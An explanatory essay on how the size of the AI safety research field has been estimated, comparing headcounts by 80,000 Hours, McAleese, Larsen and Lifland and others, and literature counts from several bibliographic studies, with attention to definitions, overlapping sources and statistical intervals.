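Benjamin Hilton produced both headcounts that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published. In 2022 he estimated that the field had around 300 people, about two-thirds of them in technical research, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. On 19 December he replaced this with 400 people, about three-quarters of them technical, and an interval of 200 to 1,000. He hoped the new figure was a better estimate and said it did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers, so the increase from 300 to 400 comes from a change of method.

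The new estimate of 400 was largely consistent with the old one, since the geometric midpoint of the first interval was √(100 × 1,500), or about 387. The bigger change was in the precision he claimed. The top of the first interval was 15 times the bottom, while the top of the new one was only five times the bottom.

Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out machine-learning engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. He also left out people trying to improve institutions' decisions, prevent war between great powers or build effective altruism, although this work might indirectly affect AI risk. By the same rule, he didn't count his own time writing about AI risk for 80,000 Hours.

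Some readers thought 300 was surprisingly low. One asked how the number could be so small when AI had been at the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade, and another said they had met many effective altruists who focused on AI. Hilton replied that his definition was strict, that the field had few senior people to train newcomers, and that effective altruism was small. He guessed that 1,000 to 2,000 effective altruists focused on existential risk or the long-term future, in which case 300 people would be 15% to 30% of them.

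### The AI Watch database

Hilton based his first estimate on the AI Watch database. For each organisation in it, he guessed what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate took him three or four hours.

Issa Rice began building AI Watch in October 2017, with data from three other contributors and some funding from one of them, Vipul Naik. Each record covers one position and lists the person, organisation, job title and, where known, start and end dates. AI Watch instructs contributors to find these details on current and archived team pages, LinkedIn, blogs and Facebook.

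On AI Watch's *About* page, Rice wrote that he had no firm criteria for including people. He generally looked for original public work on AI safety, but he also added office managers. If a company was trying to build artificial general intelligence and he couldn't tell which employees worked on safety, he added everyone. As a result, the number of people listed at an organisation can be many times the number of alignment researchers there.

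The version of AI Watch last updated in June 2024 lists 185 people at MIRI, where McAleese counted ten researchers in 2022. The 185 include former staff and prominent supporters such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. Of the 9,061 positions in the database, 6,172 have no end date. Many of those people were presumably still in their jobs, but they can't be told apart in the database from people who left without anyone updating the record. About 90% of the positions also lack a label for how they relate to AI safety, so Hilton couldn't simply have filtered the database for safety researchers.

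Some people appear twice. The CHAI list has both Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative list has both Jaan Tallinn and Jan Tallinn. Contributors can run a check for shared surnames within an organisation, which would catch both pairs, but someone still has to correct the entries.

Rice acknowledged that the database was also missing some individual researchers, interns and former staff. A reader of McAleese's post complained in 2022 that the database lacked John Wentworth and several SERI MATS mentors, and apparently had no entries for Conjecture, ARC, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's figures, those four organisations had 26 researchers in total, so leaving them out would have mattered less than misjudging how many people at OpenAI or DeepMind worked on safety.

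Hilton warned that his estimate could be too low if AI Watch was missing data, or too high if it counted people twice or included people who had left. These errors may not cancel out.

### Three inputs and one total

Hilton used three estimates for the revised figure. One was a new estimate from AI Watch, one adapted Leech's model of academic work, and one reused McAleese's count. The table gives each estimate's mean and 90% interval in full-time equivalents, with strategy included under governance.

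| Input | Technical | Interval | Governance | Interval | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 | 51–359 | 347 |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 | 48–268 | 680 |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 | 110–552 | 81 | 36–193 | 348 |

Hilton combined the three inputs for each area using a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This gives (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312, for technical research and (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3), or about 107, for governance. The total is 419, which rounds to the published 400, and technical research makes up 74% of it.

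A geometric mean suits guesses that are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by a fixed number of people. It treats half the true value and double the true value as equally bad estimates, so a single high figure has less influence. The ordinary averages would have been 348 and 111, for a total of 458. The geometric mean also fits Hilton's assumption that the uncertainty was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, because taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging logarithms.

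The total depends heavily on the input from Leech. The other two sources alone would give about 229 technical and 111 governance workers, or 340 people, so most of the increase from 300 to 400 came from adding Leech. Of the three sources, Leech also fits Hilton's rules least well. Leech's own comparison used about 110 people in EA safety, and if the adapted version started from a similar number, most of the 580 must be academics outside the dedicated organisations. Hilton changed Leech's proportions to match his narrower definition, but a model designed to capture indirect contributions is an awkward way to count people who work on the problem directly.

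He also gave the three inputs equal weight, although the Leech interval was by far the widest. Weighting each input by the precision its interval implies would lower the total to about 380, which still rounds to 400. The headline figure therefore depends less on the weights than on including the Leech estimate.

The totals from AI Watch and McAleese, 347 and 348, are close only by coincidence. AI Watch's technical figure is 71 lower than McAleese's, and its governance figure is 70 higher. Independent researchers may explain much of the technical gap, because Hilton went through AI Watch by organisation, whereas McAleese had added about 80 people from outside the groups he listed. The governance gap is harder to explain and suggests that the two sources used different criteria for who counted.

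### Testing the combined interval

As with McAleese's rows, the width of the combined interval depends on how independent the errors are. A rough calculation can treat the logarithm of each estimate as following a bell curve, on which a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the technical estimate from AI Watch, the width in logarithms is ln(536/76) = 1.95, so the standard deviation is 1.95/3.29, or 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.82 for Leech and 0.49 for McAleese.

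If the three errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is √(0.59² + 0.82² + 0.49²)/3, or about 0.37. The interval then runs from 312/1.85 to 312 × 1.85, or about 170 to 580. If the errors always move together, the standard deviation is the plain average of the three, 0.63. The factor then rises to 2.84 and the interval widens to about 110 to 890, which is no narrower than the interval for an average single input.

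| Correlation between the inputs' errors | Technical | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170–580 | 65–180 | 230–760 |
| One half | 130–740 | 50–220 | 180–960 |
| Complete | 110–890 | 45–260 | 150–1,150 |

The errors in the three inputs are unlikely to be completely independent. AI Watch's contributors and McAleese both relied on team pages and LinkedIn, so an out-of-date page could mislead them in the same way. All three inputs include MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Hilton applied one definition to all three, as McAleese had done with all his rows. But the errors need not be identical, since a wrong guess about the relevance of academic computer science would affect only the input from Leech.

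Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 people is close to what a correlation of one half between the three estimates would produce. At that correlation, three equally precise estimates contain as much information as one and a half independent ones. His interval therefore looks reasonable given the uncertainty he described.

These calculations treat Hilton's means as medians, although the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median. Using the multiplicative midpoints of the three technical intervals instead would lower the centre from 312 to 288 and reduce both ends by about 8%. The table's totals add the technical and governance limits, which assumes that when one estimate is too high, the other is too. If those errors were also independent, the top row would narrow to about 260–700.

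A more serious simplification is to treat the differences between the inputs as noise around one true number. Leech's model may be higher because it counts different people. If so, averaging it with the others gives a compromise between definitions. Someone who thought one of the three methods was right, but had no idea which, should give each a one-third probability. That gives a range of roughly 95 to 1,130 technical workers, which is wider than the range in any row of the table.

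### People in supporting roles

80,000 Hours also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles. Hilton had calculated a mean of 770, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. He worked out the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022 at organisations for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to estimate how many support staff the whole field had.

The lower limit of two support workers cannot be right. AI Impacts, a research group with about four staff, listed two on its own website, which would leave none for the rest of the field. The limit probably comes from Hilton's assumption that the ratio followed a bell curve, since a wide enough bell curve includes values at which almost everyone is a researcher. For a field with 400 direct workers, 770 support workers would mean that about a third of all staff worked directly on the problem. That share would be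 one in seven at the upper limit of 2,357 support workers and 99.5% at the lower limit.

AI Watch was also poorly suited to this calculation because Rice listed a company's entire staff when he could not identify who worked on safety. A salesperson or product engineer might therefore be counted as support for safety research, which would push the estimate up. Research organisations do employ many people who are not researchers, as the figure of 800 suggests, but the interval is too wide to show whether the field was short of them.

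### Why Hilton stopped after two days

Hilton spent about two days on the revised estimate and thought more work would not improve it enough to affect anyone's decisions. The increase from 300 to 400 was proportionally large, but both numbers described a highly neglected field. He also doubted that more work would fix the errors in the underlying data, and any better version would still involve many subjective judgements about who counted. He expected the errors to roughly cancel out, as people usually hope with a Fermi estimate.

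Spending two days on the estimate was sensible for Hilton's purpose. If a newcomer adds k/N, going from 300 to 400 people lowers the value of one more person by only a quarter. The estimate was less suitable for other uses. A funder deciding between technical research and governance would want to know whether 81 or 151 people worked on governance, and that could not be determined from Hilton's inputs. One reader, Aaron Mai, asked him to add similar estimates for other problems, since people judge neglectedness by comparison.

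Errors from a shared definition would not cancel out as Hilton hoped. When he published the first estimate, he thought ambiguity about whom to count was a much smaller problem than errors in the data. By January 2023, he included doubts about whom to count in his uncertainty and thought they would be very difficult to reduce. This later view fits the evidence from McAleese's count better.

### Estimates that cite one another

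Several estimates that appeared to confirm each other by early 2023 drew on one another or on the same database. In September 2022, McAleese listed the 80,000 Hours figure of 300 among earlier estimates and noted that his own total was similar. Hilton then used McAleese's count as a third of the evidence for 400. Todd, who had changed his estimate to 300 technical researchers, told McAleese that their figures seemed close. But Todd's figure was based on a few sources, including AI Watch, the database behind Hilton's first estimate and part of his second.

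Hilton's original estimate of 300 included everyone working directly on the problem, about 200 of whom were technical. McAleese and Todd's 300 included only technical people, so Hilton's technical figure was lower than theirs by about 100 people, or a third.

The overlap is only partial, and there is no sign that McAleese adjusted his table to match 80,000 Hours. His count would be useful evidence on its own. But Hilton's 400 is not an independent check on McAleese's 400, because McAleese's data helped to produce it. Todd's agreement also adds little, since an error in AI Watch could have affected both his estimate and Hilton's.

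*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* starts from McAleese's own 2022 figures of 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, almost the same split as Hilton's rounded result. The 2022 count, the 80,000 Hours revision and the starting point of the 2025 analysis all come from McAleese's original table, so they are not three independent sources for a field of 400 people.

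## Staffing by research agenda in the summer of 2022

In August 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gave the fullest account of how many people worked on each research agenda, such as interpretability or the mathematics of decision-making. A total of 300 technical researchers doesn't show that split. The survey took about 75 hours of work. Thomas Larsen wrote about 85% of it, mostly while he was in the SERI MATS training programme, and Eli Lifland wrote the rest. Its table has 24 rows, each describing a group or project, the problem it focused on and its approach. Nearly all the rows also give a rough staff size.

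Larsen and Lifland warned that the groups had not endorsed these descriptions. The two knew little about academic alignment research and included only a few academics, and they left out many independent researchers. They used question marks to mark the staff figures for Anthropic, CHAI and the whole of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as guesses. They expected to get some things wrong and revised the table over the following weeks as readers sent corrections.

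The staff figures also mix several units. The table lists 11 research staff at MIRI, 10 employees at the non-profit Ought and seven students in David Krueger's laboratory, while one row covers a single person's summer project. If each person counts as one full-time researcher, and FHI's count includes only its causal group, the 22 rows with a number total 227 to 248 people. This range is narrow only because most rows give a single figure, so it is a poor measure of the real uncertainty.

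### Sorting the rows by agenda

A research agenda is a line of work with its own idea of the problem and its own method. The rows fall roughly into six agendas.

Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. OpenAI planned to train models on human ratings and then use other AI systems to help the raters judge more difficult work. Ought wanted to supervise each step of a system's reasoning as well as the result. CHAI's best-known work also fits here because it concerns how a machine learns what people want. In Stuart Russell's version, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are, which gives it a reason to defer to that person.

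Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing. At Anthropic, Chris Olah's team looked for small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable task. Agent foundations researchers mostly use mathematics to study what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. MIRI specialised in this, and FHI's causal group used related methods to study a system's incentives.

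Research on robustness and generalisation studies how AI systems behave in situations unlike those in their training. A paper from Krueger's laboratory described an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

The last two agendas were much smaller. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used game theory to study how several powerful AI systems might cooperate, aiming to prevent futures with enormous suffering. Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher, studied how to align an AI that learns the way a human brain does, and a project called Team Shard studied how the brain's reward system gives people their values.

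The next table assigns each row to the agenda that seems closest to its main work.

| Agenda | Groups and projects | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight and value learning | OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Ought, Truthful AI, externalised reasoning oversight | 91–96 |
| Interpretability | Anthropic, Conjecture, Redwood Research, ARC | 70–73 |
| Robustness and generalisation | Jacob Steinhardt, Fund for Alignment Research, Center for AI Safety, David Krueger, Aligned AI | 34–40 |
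| Agent foundations and theory | MIRI, FHI's causal group, John Wentworth's selection theorems | 16 |
| Suffering risks and cooperation | CLR, Encultured AI | 8–13 |
| Brain-like AI | Steven Byrnes and others, Team Shard | 8–10 |

Sam Bowman's group at New York University and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT would both come under the first agenda, but their rows have no staff figure. McAleese estimated that they had eight and five people, respectively.

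Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, similarly saw a few agendas that organisations pursued at scale, mainly training on human feedback and interpretability, and a long tail of ideas with one to three people each. He thought many of those ideas could grow but lacked an institution to support them, which was why the Fund existed.

### Why the split is unstable

DeepMind, CHAI and Anthropic make up about a third of the people in the table, and none of the three had a single agenda. Rohin Shah, a member of DeepMind's alignment team, told Larsen that one could describe individual members' agendas, but that the team had no unified one. He and his colleagues had worked on oversight, interpretability, the definition of an agent and systems that learn the wrong goal. A former intern at CHAI described CHAI as a collection of researchers doing different things, with Russell's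 students pursuing their own agendas, which only sometimes overlapped with his. Anthropic trained language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also studied their internal workings.

The table gives one staff figure for each of these groups, so sorting their staff by agenda means guessing how people divided their time. The next table shows the lowest and highest counts for each agenda. The lowest leaves out all three groups, and the highest includes all of a group's staff under every agenda on which it did some work.

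| Agenda | Without DeepMind, CHAI and Anthropic | With all their staff wherever they did such work |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight and value learning | 51 | 126–131 |
| Interpretability | 35–38 | 110–118 |
| Robustness and generalisation | 34–40 | 54–65 |
| Agent foundations and theory | 16 | 36–41 |

The interpretability figure could therefore vary by a factor of three. Moving only DeepMind from oversight to interpretability would reverse the order of the two largest agendas, leaving 71 people in oversight and 90 to 98 in interpretability.

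An equal split is a reasonable default without inside knowledge. If each of the three groups divided its staff equally among the agendas it worked on, oversight would have about 84 people, interpretability 70, robustness 43 and theory 22. This is close to the original sorting, so the order is probably right, although it can't be confirmed from the table. Even the lower column is not a true minimum, because Redwood also trained models against inputs designed to make them fail, and Conjecture also studied how to do alignment research well and how language models might speed it up.

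The counts for the small agendas depend less on these choices, because none of the three big groups appears to have done much on brain-like AI or suffering risks. Even there, the labels are imprecise. After Jesse Clifton of CLR commented, Larsen added that CLR also worked on AI forecasting, malevolent actors and coordination between systems built with current methods.

The figure for theory may be too low, because theory needs little computing power, so people can do it alone, and the table leaves out most people who worked alone. McAleese found about 80 people outside the groups he listed. If half of them worked on theory, its count would rise from 16 to 56, more than the count for robustness.

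Larsen and Lifland also sorted 12 of the groups and projects by how much they experimented with real AI systems. This split is easier to use because it puts each group in only one category. The mostly conceptual groups, MIRI, ARC and Wentworth's project, had 16 people. The mixed groups, DeepMind, CHAI and Team Shard, had 44 to 51 people. The mostly applied groups, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood, had 110 to 113 people, or nearly two-thirds of the total.

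### What readers corrected

Many of the corrections came from members of the groups. Someone on DeepMind's alignment team gave the figure of 20 to 25 people, which excludes the separate strategy and governance team. Another reader had complained that the overview gave DeepMind, with more than 20 people and years of work, less detail than Team Shard, which a few people had started months before. He suggested adding each project's number of people and age to the table, and the revised version has both.

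Krueger called the lack of academic groups in the original version "a pretty glaring oversight". He named his own group and those of Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Bowman, all of which now have rows. He also named Roger Grosse at Toronto, Aleksander Madry at MIT, Percy Liang at Stanford and Scott Niekum at Massachusetts, none of whom has a row.

The discussion that followed showed why outsiders found academics hard to classify. One participant spent about two hours on the academics' papers and websites and could quickly summarise the research, but struggled to work out why the academics were doing it. That made it hard to fill in the table's column for the problem each group had chosen.

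### Comparison with McAleese's count

McAleese published his count about a month after the overview. Fifteen groups have a number in both the overview and his table of technical researchers.

| Group | Larsen and Lifland | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 35 technical staff | 15 |
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers | 20 |
| Conjecture | About 20 FTE | 10 |
| CHAI | About 20 FTE | 25 |
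| DeepMind | 20–25 FTE | 20 |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 research staff | 12 |
| MIRI | 11 research staff | 10 |
| Center for AI Safety | 7–10 FTE | 10 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 9 students and postdocs | 8 |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 4 leaders and about 5 engineers | 10 |
| David Krueger's group | 7 students | 7 |
| FHI | About 3 in the causal group, about 20 in all | 10 |
| ARC | 3 researchers | 2 |
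| Encultured AI | About 3 people | 2 |
| Aligned AI | 2–5 researchers | 4 |
| **Total, with 3 for FHI** | **191–205** | **165** |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Conjecture account for the whole difference between the totals. The overview lists 85 people at these three organizations, while McAleese lists 45. For the other 12 groups, the overview lists 106 to 120 people and McAleese lists 120.

The two figures for Anthropic measure different things. Larsen and Lifland gave the number of technical staff, which would include engineers who built and trained its models, whereas McAleese meant to count only people working on safety. The figures agree if about three in seven of the technical staff worked on safety. Anyone who regards all of Anthropic's work as safety research would prefer Larsen and Lifland's figure of 35. Larsen probably didn't see all of it that way, because he suspected that its research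 on how performance improves with scale was helping to advance capabilities.

This explanation doesn't work for OpenAI, because the overview lists 100 capabilities researchers separately from the 30 in alignment. McAleese had relied partly on the author lists of OpenAI's safety papers, so he could have missed people who hadn't published. He also counted ten non-technical researchers at OpenAI in his other table. Adding them gives 30, which would explain the difference if Larsen and Lifland had included people working on policy, but they didn't say whether they had.

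The overview's figure for Conjecture probably covers the whole organisation, including non-researchers. The overview also describes Refine, Conjecture's programme for people developing new research ideas, as part of the company. McAleese counted Refine participants under "Other", so some of the missing ten may be elsewhere in his total.

The estimates for FHI are harder to reconcile. Larsen and Lifland thought its main technical work was the causal group, a joint effort with DeepMind that had about three people. McAleese's figure is ten, and the whole institute had about 20 people. His ten may include non-technical staff, because much of FHI's work was non-technical but it has no row in his non-technical table. If only the causal group was technical, his figure is about seven too high.

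McAleese also classified technical research differently from the overview. He put CLR in his non-technical table with five people, while the overview counts its game theory work as technical alignment research and estimates five to ten people. Ought and Truthful AI, with about ten people each in the overview, have no rows of their own in his tables. He also listed GoodAI, Apart Research and groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon, 19 people in all, which have no rows in the overview.

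The comparison supports McAleese's count. Every figure in the overview for a whole group falls within his 95% interval for that group. Using the overview's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Conjecture would raise his technical total only from 277 to 317. But both sources relied on public information and on people in the same community, so they could be wrong in the same ways.

### How many people worked on superhuman systems?

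In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that the field was in worse shape than even these numbers suggested. He considered McAleese's figure of 300 technical researchers plausible "if we're counting generously". He compared it with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers, or about 300 for every alignment researcher, noting that 30,000 people had attended a single conference in 2021. By his account, OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people in a company of about 400.

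His main argument was about what the 300 were doing. Developers were aligning their models by having people rate the outputs and training the models to earn better ratings. He accepted that this worked fairly well for existing models, but a much more capable model might propose a complicated business plan with a large amount of computer code. If nobody could follow the plan well enough to tell whether it would break the law, nobody could rate it reliably, and the training would no longer prevent bad behaviour. He therefore focused on how many people were working on ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

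He thought there were hardly any. In his view, many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the others were doing loosely related work or developing methods that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. He was glad people were studying interpretability but doubted it would be ready in time. The companies planned to extend human feedback as far as possible and then use AI to help with supervision. He considered this the closest thing to a real plan and thought it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

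The overview only partly supports Aschenbrenner's account. It lists scalable oversight as the problem at OpenAI and Ought, which had 40 people between them, and as one of several at DeepMind. Counting all of DeepMind's alignment staff would raise the total to 60–65. DeepMind said in a May 2022 job advertisement that one of its teams worked on the problem Aschenbrenner described, which is how to make highly capable systems do what people want even when people find it hard to know what that is. His claim about theory also looks too strong for the organisations, since the mostly conceptual groups had only about 9% of the staff that Larsen and Lifland sorted. It may fit the independent researchers better.

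The ratio at OpenAI depends heavily on which groups are compared. Aschenbrenner compared the entire staff of 400, including people who did no research, with one team of seven, which gives a ratio of about 57 to 1. Larsen and Lifland compared 100 capabilities researchers with 30 alignment researchers, which gives about 3 to 1. Part of the difference may also come from staff changing jobs in the seven months between the two estimates.

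However, better staffing data would not settle whether Aschenbrenner was right, because he was mainly judging the research. He wanted work with a plausible path to a solution within a few years, and forty people could be studying oversight without any of their work meeting that standard. Someone who expects interpretability to succeed would count dozens of people he left out.

Some replies challenged Aschenbrenner's belief that the problem could be solved. One commenter argued that people, companies and countries have conflicting values, so no AI could be aligned with all of them, and that effective altruists should put more effort into slowing AI down. Another replied that this standard was too high, because a superintelligent system that followed the wishes of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humanity. Aschenbrenner was optimistic. He thought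 that alignment was a machine-learning problem on which researchers could run experiments, and that progress had been slow mainly because so little effort had gone into it.

### Later attempts to count by agenda

In November 2023 Gavin Leech and a collaborator reviewed every active technical safety agenda they had heard of. They organised their list by agenda rather than by organisation, so a company's staff could be divided among several kinds of work, and they estimated full-time equivalents for many entries. They estimated that 80 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Apollo and smaller groups were trying to reconstruct in detail what neural networks compute. They listed 2.5 people for one of Redwood's projects, which suggests that they tried to account for people who split their time.

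They acknowledged that their categories overlapped substantially. Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger of Redwood are each named under more than one agenda. Redwood's entire budget of $5.3 million appears under two of its projects, so adding up the budgets would count it twice. Several estimates have question marks, and some entries, including the one for attacks on current models to find their weaknesses, have a question mark instead of a number.

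Leech and his collaborator estimated that about 1,000 people worked on improving models' behaviour by training on their outputs, the kind of work that Aschenbrenner thought would not scale. That is more than most estimates of the whole field, and more than the 600 technical workers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted two years later. The estimate includes people making commercial products more useful, and the reviewers themselves said that this category was not really an agenda. Including it makes safety research look like a larger field working mostly on one idea, rather than a small field spread across many.

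The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covered much more material, including all of that year's Alignment Forum posts, but its contributors spent only about two hours on each entry. The review put companies in their own section, apart from the research agendas. In the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety data table, the rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta list papers and names but leave the staff column blank. This avoids giving one number for a company with many agendas.

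Some people also still appear under more than one entry in the new layout. The *Google Deepmind* entry names Neel Nanda and refers readers to interpretability and scalable oversight, and the *Pragmatic interpretability* entry names him again. The second list also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to work on the agenda full-time. The lists identify people who have contributed to an agenda, but estimating its staff also requires knowing what share of their time each person spends on it.

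Even people inside a company may struggle to say how many of their colleagues work on alignment. In 2024 a reader asked how many people were on DeepMind's alignment and frontier safety teams. An employee answered that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries, not counting people who worked on the safety of current products.

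## Counting papers, authors and survey answers

Papers and forum posts have titles, dates and named authors, so people can count them without guessing who at DeepMind works on alignment. They still have to decide which papers count as alignment research, and inclusion criteria varied far more among the period's literature counts than among its headcounts.

### Papers chosen by motive

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research. They included a paper only if worry about transformative AI had motivated it, and left out work its authors would probably have written without that worry. Each paper also had to have substantial content on safety and be meant for other researchers, but it did not have to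 be peer reviewed.

Riedel and Deibel admitted that judging motive is subjective, but without the rule they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. Most people who study these are thinking about current systems.

They tried to be complete only for formal papers that 17 organisations with some focus on safety had produced since 2016. These came to about 360 items. They also collected, less systematically, about 570 other items, which were older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere.

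They found a drop in technical papers in 2020 that they couldn't explain. Its size depends on what one counts.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal papers and web items together | 125 | 161 | +29% |

None of the headcounts suggests that the field lost a third of its staff in 2020. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and delays before organisations reported new papers to them as possible explanations for the drop in technical papers. The pandemic and the delays should also have reduced the number of papers on governance and strategy, but that number did not fall. Riedel and Deibel advised readers to trust the 2020 numbers even less than the others.

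### Sorting forum posts and preprints by computer

For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used that database as a starting point for a larger collection. They analysed 2,845 items from the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They chose the arXiv papers by hand and would rather miss some relevant papers than include irrelevant ones.

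To sort the items by subject, they ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model that turns a scientific document into a list of numbers. Documents about similar things get similar lists. A second program, UMAP, then reduced each list to a point on a map, keeping close neighbours close together.

They found groups with a method called k-means. The computer starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its items and repeats both steps until the groups settle. More groups always fit the items more tightly, so the researchers looked for the point at which adding another brought little improvement. They settled on five:

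- Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, usually after training with rewards.
- Alignment foundations covers the basic concepts and mathematics.
- Tool alignment deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- Value alignment is about working out what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it.

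People skimmed the items in each computer-generated group and looked at who had written most of them, then chose a name for the group. Kirchner and his colleagues warned that formatting differences between forum posts and preprints could have affected the sorting. The group sizes in their paper add up to 3,201 instead of 2,845, so they are at best a rough guide to proportions.

The five groups don't match the research agendas in Larsen and Lifland's staff table. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a review that reused the groups, put both interpretability and scalable oversight under tool alignment. Those were the two largest agendas in the table, so the groups can't help decide which was larger.

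The alignment foundations items were mostly forum posts, and of the five groups, this one had the most uneven distribution of items among authors. Across the whole collection, six researchers had each written more than 60 items. A few prolific theorists can write a large share of a forum's posts, so the number of theory posts is a poor guide to how many people worked on theory.

### Why output can grow faster than staff

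Kirchner and colleagues found that output rose from under 20 items a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Neither figure is solid. The paper came out on 6 June 2022, so the 2022 figure must cover only part of the year. The 2017 figure probably covers little besides forum posts, because the 17 organisations Riedel and Deibel covered averaged about 70 formal papers a year on their own from 2016 to 2020. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018.

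At first the growth seemed to come from the forum, while the number of preprints fell after 2019. The researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers, which is likely with a collection built on a bibliography from 2020. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, scored everything in arXiv's main AI category with it, and added the papers that scored above 75%. With these included, the number of preprints rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

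This makes it unlikely that preprints really declined, although the new total depends on the cutoff. The researchers chose 75% after looking at how forum posts scored and skimming some of the papers, and a lower cutoff would have added more papers.

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure the growth in staff, because output also depends on how much each person produces. A rise from 20 items to 400 is twentyfold, while Todd's figures of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 300 in 2022 give a tenfold rise. If both were right, output per person would have doubled.

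That could happen without anyone working harder. On a new forum, people can publish notes they might once have emailed to a colleague. Blog posts take less time than papers, and students and hobbyists can write them without adding much to the full-time workforce. The workforce can also grow before output does, since a laboratory that hires ten people may wait a year or more for their first papers.

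### Papers chosen by topic

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for papers on relevant topics, regardless of the researchers' motives. CSET, the Georgetown think tank where they worked, had sorted the scientific literature into clusters of papers linked by citations. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be.

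They began with 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then checked a random sample of papers from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Topic | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 |
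| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 |

The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. Riedel and Deibel wrote their rule about motive to exclude this literature. This difference explains much of why one count is more than 40 times the other.

Toner and Acharya called their work exploratory. They estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in each robustness and interpretability cluster were relevant, give or take ten percentage points. They also expected to have missed relevant papers in clusters on other topics, such as reward learning papers grouped with ordinary reinforcement learning papers.

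ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, a later and even broader count, put the number of safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000. These included work on gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which people counting the alignment field had deliberately left out. ETO found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one with CSET's analysts, who refined it by using it to label articles.

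| Source | What qualified | Years | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel, core list | Formal papers motivated by transformative AI, from 17 organisations | 2016–2020 | About 360 |
| Riedel and Deibel, everything | The same motive, with older work, web items and other organisations | To 2020 | About 930 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and hand-picked preprints | To 2022 | 2,845 |
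| Toner and Acharya | Papers in eight citation clusters | To 2021 | 15,197 |
| ETO | Articles fitting a broad definition of safety | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |

The largest total is more than 80 times the smallest. The years differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. An estimate of the field's size based on its papers would depend far more on which row is used than on how many papers a researcher is assumed to write in a year.

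### Forum authors and Lotka's law

McAleese also used the six months of forum posts behind his "Other" row to study how unevenly people contributed. He fitted Lotka's law to them, which says that if C authors have written one post each, C / X^n authors have written X posts. The exponent n is usually about 2, but 2.3 fitted the forum best, with C at about 80.

| Posts per author (X) | Authors (80 / X^2.3) | Posts by those authors |
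|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 19.2 |

McAleese did not say what share of the posts came from the most active authors, but the curve allows a rough estimate. Rounded to whole people, it implies 111 authors who wrote between one and nine posts each, 182 in all. The 11 most active, about a tenth of the authors, wrote 58 posts, or 32%, and the 80 people who posted once wrote 44%.

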